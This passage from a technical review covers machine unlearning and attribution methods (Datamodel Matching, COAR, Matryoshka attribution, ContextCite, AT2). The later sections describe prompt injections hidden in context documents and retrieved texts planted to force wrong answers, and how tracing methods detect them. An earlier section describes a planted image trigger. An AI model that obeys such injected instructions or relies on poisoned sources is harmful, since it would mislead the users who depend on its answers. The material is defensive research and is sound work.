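Georgiev and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which the oracle's outputs are available but its parameters are not. One could then fine-tune the original model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the oracle's. They call this Oracle Matching. Each example now has its own target, and the gradient vanishes once the model reaches it, so the model doesn't overshoot. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough for the model to match the oracle on most retain images outside the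 sample.

Oracle Matching is not a usable algorithm, since anyone with an oracle has no need to unlearn. Datamodel Matching (DMM) replaces the oracle's outputs with predictions. With a linear datamodel, deleting the forget set simply subtracts its members' weights, so the target for input x is

h(x) = f_x(θ) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in the forget set,

where f_x(θ) is the trained model's current output and βᵢ(x) is the weight of example i for that input. If the trained margin is 0.9 and the two deleted examples have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the target is 0.0, on the border between a correct and an incorrect classification. In practice, DMM computes a target for every class score, not just for the margin.

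The weights between different examples matter. An image's own weight is usually the largest in its datamodel, and using only that weight worked well for random forget sets. It worked much less well for sets of related images, because deleting several similar dog images affects the predictions on each of them.

To compare unlearned models with oracles, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). For each image, they collect the margins of 100 oracles and 100 unlearned models and sort each group into 20 bins. If pᵦ is the share of oracles in bin b and qᵦ the share of unlearned models, then

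KLoM = Σ pᵦ log(pᵦ / qᵦ), summed over the bins.

A score of 0 means the two distributions match. The researchers compute the score separately for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set. They report the 95th percentile for each because a good average could obscure a few bad failures.

KLoM also detects when unlearning has ruined a model, which an earlier test, U-LiRA, can miss. In U-LiRA, an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether it has unlearned an example or never seen it. The unlearning counts as perfect if the attacker can only guess, but the attacker can also only guess when a broken model gives the same output for every image. In one experiment, gradient ascent achieved a nearly perfect U-LiRA score by reducing validation accuracy by 20%. A broken model does badly on KLoM because its margins are very different from those of the oracles, which classify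 most images confidently.

The experiments used nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17, a 17-class subset of ImageNet. Some were random and others contained related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Given true oracle outputs, Oracle Matching came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the compute. Partial retraining needed more than 60% of the compute to do as well on the forget set. DMM, which uses only predicted outputs, performed nearly as well as Oracle Matching and better than all the gradient-based methods, several of which often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. This comparison favored the gradient-based methods because the researchers chose their best settings separately for each forget set. DMM's main weakness was that its outputs still differed from the oracle's on a minority of retain images. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning undoes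 some of the original model's overfitting to those images.

A theorem about ridge regression suggests that the targets help even when there is no stopping problem. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty λ on the size of the weights, and the theorem covers the case where there are more weights than examples. Only one solution is optimal for the retain set, so ordinary gradient descent on that set eventually finds it. But in directions orthogonal to every retained example, gradient descent makes progress only through the penalty, and with step size η the error after t steps is (1 − 2ηλ)ᵗ times its initial value. Oracle Matching also trains on the forget set, which contains information about those directions, so it usually reaches the solution faster, though gradient descent can be faster when the penalty is very large.

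The gap is wider when each step uses a random batch of examples, as in most deep learning. The expected squared error of Oracle Matching then shrinks exponentially, in proportion to (1 − γη)ᵗ, where γ depends on the training inputs. Under gradient descent with a fixed step size, the error can shrink no faster than 1/t². In Oracle Matching, every example matches its oracle output at the correct solution, so no batch moves the model away from it, whereas in ordinary ridge regression different batches keep moving the model in different directions. The theorem assumes true oracle outputs, so it explains why matching is fast but doesn't cover the errors that datamodels introduce into DMM.

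### The cost of the predictions

The compute figures for DMM cover only the fine-tuning. To estimate the datamodels for the main results, the researchers trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data, which is equivalent to about 10,000 full training runs. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say the method unlearns well but raise concerns about how it scales when this training is included.

Georgiev and colleagues reply that a developer computes the datamodels once and can then use them for many requests. If each request saves about 95% of a retraining run, the main version of DMM would use less total compute than retraining after roughly 10,500 requests. A less accurate datamodel may be good enough. When the researchers varied the number of models from 1,000 to 40,000, the LDS kept improving while KLoM began to level off, and 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning. That lowers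 the threshold to about 530 requests. TRAK needs about a thousandth of the compute of the regression method, which would lower the threshold to around 11. Unlearning with TRAK was less accurate but still clearly better than the earlier methods.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the same datamodels remain valid from one deletion request to the next, which nobody has shown. The experiments covered only single requests, and Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that after many updates the model may change so much that the datamodels need recalibrating. The argument that the datamodels need to be computed only once is therefore weakest for developers who receive many requests, even though they should benefit most from it.

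The number of classes is another obstacle. For CIFAR-10, 4% of the training set is 2,000 images, which require 20,000 datamodels because each image has ten class scores. Regression and TRAK can share most of the computation across these datamodels, but MAGIC, though more accurate, would need a separate pass through training for each one. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary at every position in a text, so extending DMM directly to language models would take far more computation.

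### Matching outputs in language models

Matching outputs may not be enough to remove what a language model has learned, even with perfect predictions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They fine-tuned the first model on the oracle's true outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost the same. This is essentially Oracle Matching, although they did not test DMM.

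When trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the matched model learned it much faster than the oracle. A new network with random starting parameters, matched to the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The original model's parameters had evidently kept some of its Korean even though its outputs no longer showed it. KLoM would not detect this, because it also measures only outputs. This matters most when other people can fine-tune the model, such as after a developer releases its parameters. The result may not carry over fully to DMM's setting, since Korean made up half of the training data and the forget sets in *Attribute-to-Delete* were tiny by comparison.

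Lee and colleagues' remedy is to damage the unlearned model's parameters with noise, then train it to reproduce the outputs it gave before the damage. At its strongest setting, this resisted relearning as well as retraining on filtered data did, but it used 60–80% of the compute that retraining needed. Adding such a step to DMM would use up most of the compute savings that make unlearning attractive.

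The choice of test examples can also make an unlearning method look better than it is. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares 820 unlearned versions of language models with matching retrained models. It reports that measuring closeness to the retrained model on training prompts can give better scores to models that retain some of the forgotten knowledge. Its tests therefore include paraphrases of the forgotten facts that were not used in training or unlearning. The DMM experiments compute forget-set scores on the same images that the model was fine-tuned on. They don't test altered versions of those images, so they don't show whether the forgetting extends to such versions.

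## Removing parts of a trained model or of its prompt

COAR and ContextCite use the regression behind datamodels but apply it to a trained model, so each trial takes a forward pass (one run of the model on one input) instead of a training run. COAR disables random sets of the network's components, and ContextCite deletes random sentences from the prompt. Researchers can check a prediction just as quickly by making the removal and running the model again.

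### Attributing a prediction to components

Shah and colleagues treat a network as a collection of small computing units, or components, whose size the researcher chooses. In convolutional networks they use filters, each of which scans the image for one pattern. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, they use single rows of the weight matrices. They ablate a component by setting its weights to zero.

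COAR (component attribution via regression) explains one prediction at a time.

1. Pick a random set containing a fixed share of the components, and ablate them all.
2. Run the damaged network on the image and record its margin.
3. Repeat this many times with new random sets.
4. Use least squares to fit one weight per component and a constant b, so that

predicted margin = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components still in place.

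A component with a positive weight raises the margin, and one with a negative weight lowers it. Shah and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers.

| Network and dataset | Components | Share ablated per trial | Trials per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet | 82,944 rows | 5% | 200,000 |

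COAR runs more trials on each network than the network has components, so it does not need the sparsity penalty that datamodels do. It uses up to 200,000 forward passes per image explained, but it still beat the alternatives with a fifth to a half as many.

To test the weights, the researchers ablated new random sets of components and measured the correlation between predicted and actual margins. With 5% of the ResNet-50's filters ablated, the average correlation was 0.65. The best alternative, leave-one-out, scores each component by the change in margin when only that component is ablated, and it reached 0.34. On CIFAR-10, COAR's correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the ablated share rose from the 10% used for fitting to 15%.

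Leave-one-out measures a filter's effect in an otherwise intact network, but the ResNet-50 test removed 1,136 filters at once. COAR averages each filter's effect over networks that are already missing many others, which is probably why it predicts large ablations better. The difference matters most when components can substitute for one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup attention heads, units of a language model that take over a task when the primary heads for that task are disabled. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665 at distinguishing backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's effect before and after disabling the primary heads raised the score to 0.941, though the test covered only one model and one benchmark.

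With a correlation of 0.65, COAR's predictions leave more than half of the variation in the margin unexplained. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that adding up separate scores leaves out the relationships between components. Shah and colleagues suggest that decision trees or other nonlinear functions might predict better, though the answer would be harder to read.

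### Editing a model by ablation

If the weights are accurate, they should also reveal which components to disable in order to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. COAR-Edit starts with two sets of examples: targets, on which the behaviour should change, and references, on which it should stay the same. It computes COAR weights for all of them and gives each component a t-statistic:

τᵢ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R)

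Here μ_T and μ_R are the component's average weights on the targets and the references, σ_T² and σ_R² are the variances of those weights, and n_T and n_R are the numbers of targets and references. A large positive τ means the component helps the targets more than the references, by more than the spread between examples would explain. Ablating the components with the highest τ therefore lowers the margin on the targets, and ablating those with the lowest τ raises it.

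Some edits changed very few components. Zeroing eight of the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on the ImageNet class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%, with no noticeable effect on other classes. In another experiment, the researchers planted a blue square in half of the "airplane" images used to train a CIFAR-10 network. Adding the square to test images then reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. Zeroing 25 filters raised accuracy on those images to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point.

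COAR-Edit also improved a network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Networks trained on it learn to rely on the background and do badly on birds shown against the less common one. Zeroing 210 filters raised accuracy on the worst group from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. The edit used only 20 training examples from each group. A similar edit on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85% but reduced overall test accuracy by 5%.

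The fence edit does not show that the influence of the fence photographs is gone, although Shah and colleagues call it "forgetting". They measured how often the edited network recognised fences, but did not compare it with a network retrained without the fence photographs. A retrained network would not have learned to use the label, while the edited one still got a fifth of the fences right. The fence photographs also affected the other 22,712 filters, which the edit left unchanged. A little more training might restore the network's ability to recognise fences, as it restored Korean in Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiment. Datamodel Matching has the stricter goal of reproducing a retrained model's outputs.

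### Why zeroing a component is not removing it

The layers after a filter were trained on its usual outputs, and a constant zero may be unlike any of them. The change in margin after ablation therefore combines the loss of the filter's information with the disturbance from an unusual value. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and define COAR's task as predicting the effect of the ablation, whatever its cause. COAR can predict that effect correctly, but it is risky to read a weight as the component's contribution to normal operation.

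The disturbance caused by the substitute value can be large. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. On standard language tasks, the remaining damage was usually much smaller than the extra damage caused by common substitutes, such as zero or the component's average output. Much of a component's importance, as measured with those common substitutes, may therefore come from the substitute value.

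Ablating a component can also give a misleading idea of how the network would have performed if trained without it. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compared ablation with retraining in networks that label every position in a sequence. Ablating the blocks that gather distant context suggested that about half of the networks' above-chance performance depended on them. Networks trained without the blocks lost less accuracy than the ablated ones in every comparison, because they got most of that context through their normalisation layers. The ablation results also varied 6.7 times as much across random seeds as the retraining results.

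### Learning a ranking of components

COAR has had little outside testing, and newer work on component attribution has moved away from regression. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper, uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of components. For any number k, the top k components should be enough to preserve the model's behaviour on a task. The sets are nested like Russian dolls, since the top 20 include the top 10.

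Each training step draws a random k and gives component i a mask value

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c),

where sᵢ is its current score, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is chosen so that the values add up to k. The method then runs the model on a prompt while blending each component's output with its output on a contrasting prompt that has a different answer. The closer αᵢ is to 0, the more of the contrasting output the blend contains. If the model's answer suffers, gradient descent raises the scores of the components it needed. The substitute values come from a real prompt, so they should be less disruptive than zeros, although a blend can still be unusual.

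Matryoshka attribution took first place on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a ranking preserves a language model's behaviour when only the top-ranked components are left intact. It scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues point out that this score is flawed because it has no upper limit and mostly reflects large sets of components. They added a measure that rewards small sets, on which their method either beat Integrated Gradients, an older gradient-based technique, or came close behind it. The comparisons did not include COAR, which predicts how much the output on one input will change, whereas Matryoshka attribution produces a single ranking for a whole task.

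The same procedure can rank changes to a model's weights. It then blends the weights from before and after fine-tuning, rather than the outputs on two prompts. Reinforcement learning supplies the training signal, so the procedure can target any behaviour that a scoring model can judge. Arora and colleagues applied it to the refusals that chat models learn in fine-tuning and found that these refusals depended on a small share of the weight changes, largely separate from those behind general ability. This use is closer to training data attribution because it concerns what training changed, but it locates the change in the weights and does not trace it to training examples.

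### Attributing a statement to the prompt

Language models often answer from documents supplied in the prompt, and a reader may want to know where a statement came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite to find a statement's causal sources, the parts of those documents that led the model to produce it. These can differ from its supporting sources, which imply the statement. If a model misreads a date and states the wrong year, the misread sentence caused the answer, but no source supports it. A sentence may also support an answer that the model knew from training and would have given without it.

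ContextCite takes a finished response and works out which sentences of the context it depended on.

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. Run the model on what is left and compute p, the probability that it would produce the original response word for word. There is no need to generate a new response.
4. Convert p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, while logits can take any value, which suits a weighted sum better.
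5. After enough trials, fit a linear regression that predicts the logit from the sentences kept, with a sparsity penalty like the one for datamodels. The weights are the scores.

Suppose the predicted logit is 2 with the full context, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, and one sentence has a weight of 3. Removing that sentence lowers the predicted logit to −1 and the probability to 27%.

In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 random deletions. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 observations, but the penalty makes it possible here because the answer depended mainly on two sentences. In theory, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.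 The linear form also suited this case because the effect of deleting both sentences was close to the sum of their separate effects.

The same trials can be used to attribute any statement in the response, because each forward pass gives the probability of every word. ContextCite attributes a statement using its probability given the response so far, so it can miss a source that influences the statement through earlier sentences. For example, if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the birth date from the context may barely change the second sentence's probability.

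Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on responses by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries. They measured how much less likely the response became after they deleted the top one, three or five sentences, and also computed the LDS. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, semantic similarity and the average of the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on earlier ones. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single most influential sentence, but leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences.

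Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. One example is the context "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Here "he" refers to Charlie, but if the second sentence is deleted, it refers to John. As with a zeroed filter, the measured effect then includes more than the loss of the deleted part.

### Using the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three applications, the first of which was checking answers. They gave Llama-3-8B only the context sentences that scored highest for its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the probability it assigned to "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones better than when it had the whole context.

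The second was improving answers by pruning the context. The model answered once, ContextCite found the sentences it had used, and the model answered again from those alone. Accuracy improved on both datasets. Pruning can correct a wrong answer because the model may have found the right sentences but misread them among the irrelevant ones. It cannot help when the model relied on the wrong sentences.

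The third was finding prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, but the rate varied between tests. ContextCite did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones, and 90 of 91 cases on Llama-3-8B. The last two figures cover only attacks that had worked at least partly, so they apply to tracing a bad response after the fact. None of the figures measures how often ContextCite would flag a harmless document.

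A high score is also not evidence of truth, since a prompt injection that tells the model to give a false answer gets a high score when it works. Anyone who uses the scores as citations still has to read the sentences and judge whether they support the statement, as the model does in the first application.

Causal and supporting sources overlap a good deal in practice. *SelfCite* (2025), which shares an author with ContextCite, tested ContextCite on a benchmark that scores citations by whether they support the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, ContextCite averaged 64.3 out of 100 using 32 deletions and 68.9 using 256. GPT-4o, a much larger model writing its own citations, scored 65.6.

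### Replacing repeated deletions with attention

ContextCite fits a new regression for every response, so each explanation takes at least 32 forward passes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, which learns from deletions once and then reuses what it learned. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and some heads track the relevant text much better than others. AT2 gives every head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a source by

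score = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to the source), summed over all heads.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 forward passes in all. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the effects of the deletions. Scoring a new response then requires no deletions and takes less than half as long as one forward pass. Training AT2 takes about as much compute as explaining 2,000 responses with ContextCite at 32 deletions each, so it saves compute for anyone with more responses than that to explain.

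AT2 performed about as well as separate regressions with many deletions on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, while average attention did badly on both. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, pruning the context with AT2 improved answers more than pruning with a 32-deletion regression. The researchers also used AT2 to trace a reasoning model's answer back to the text it had written beforehand.

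### Outside tests of ContextCite and AT2

Like a linear datamodel, ContextCite can go wrong when several sources contain the same information, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected. If five passages contain the same instruction, random deletion removes all five in only one trial in 32.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation by hiding an instruction five times in documents of 10,000 to 18,000 words on average, divided into 100-word passages. It used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answer. In a second test, the context was 50 retrieved texts, including false ones planted to produce a wrong answer. ContextCite was run with 500 deletions. *AttnTrace* (2025) used the same set-up and added AT2. Its ContextCite figures are identical to those in *TracLLM*, so they do not count as a separate test. The table gives precision,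 the share of picked passages that were malicious, as a range over three datasets.

| Method | Repeated instruction | Planted false texts | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–464 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–648 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 | 1–4 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 | 2–5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–645 |
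| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–44 |

Leave-one-out nearly fails, because deleting one copy of the instruction leaves four others. ContextCite does much better, but on repeated instructions it does much worse than simply giving the model each passage alone and checking whether it still produces the answer. When Wang and colleagues split an attack between two texts that worked only together, testing passages alone found 14% of the malicious texts in one experiment and 36% in another, compared with 95% and 91% for TracLLM, which searches through groups of passages. They did not report ContextCite's results on split attacks, where its random combinations of passages should help more.

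AT2 does better than ContextCite on repeated instructions, in about a hundredth of the time, but does worse on planted texts. *AttnTrace* offers two explanations. The first is that attention spreads thinly when several passages point to the same answer, and the second is that the heads that matter for one task may not matter for another. The second conflicts with AT2's good results from general training data, although those results came from ordinary questions and summaries, with no attacker involved.

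*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by using a smaller model as a stand-in and by scoring groups of sources before single ones. It reports better trade-offs between accuracy and computation than existing methods, including ContextCite. The method still has leave-one-out's basic difficulty with repeated information.
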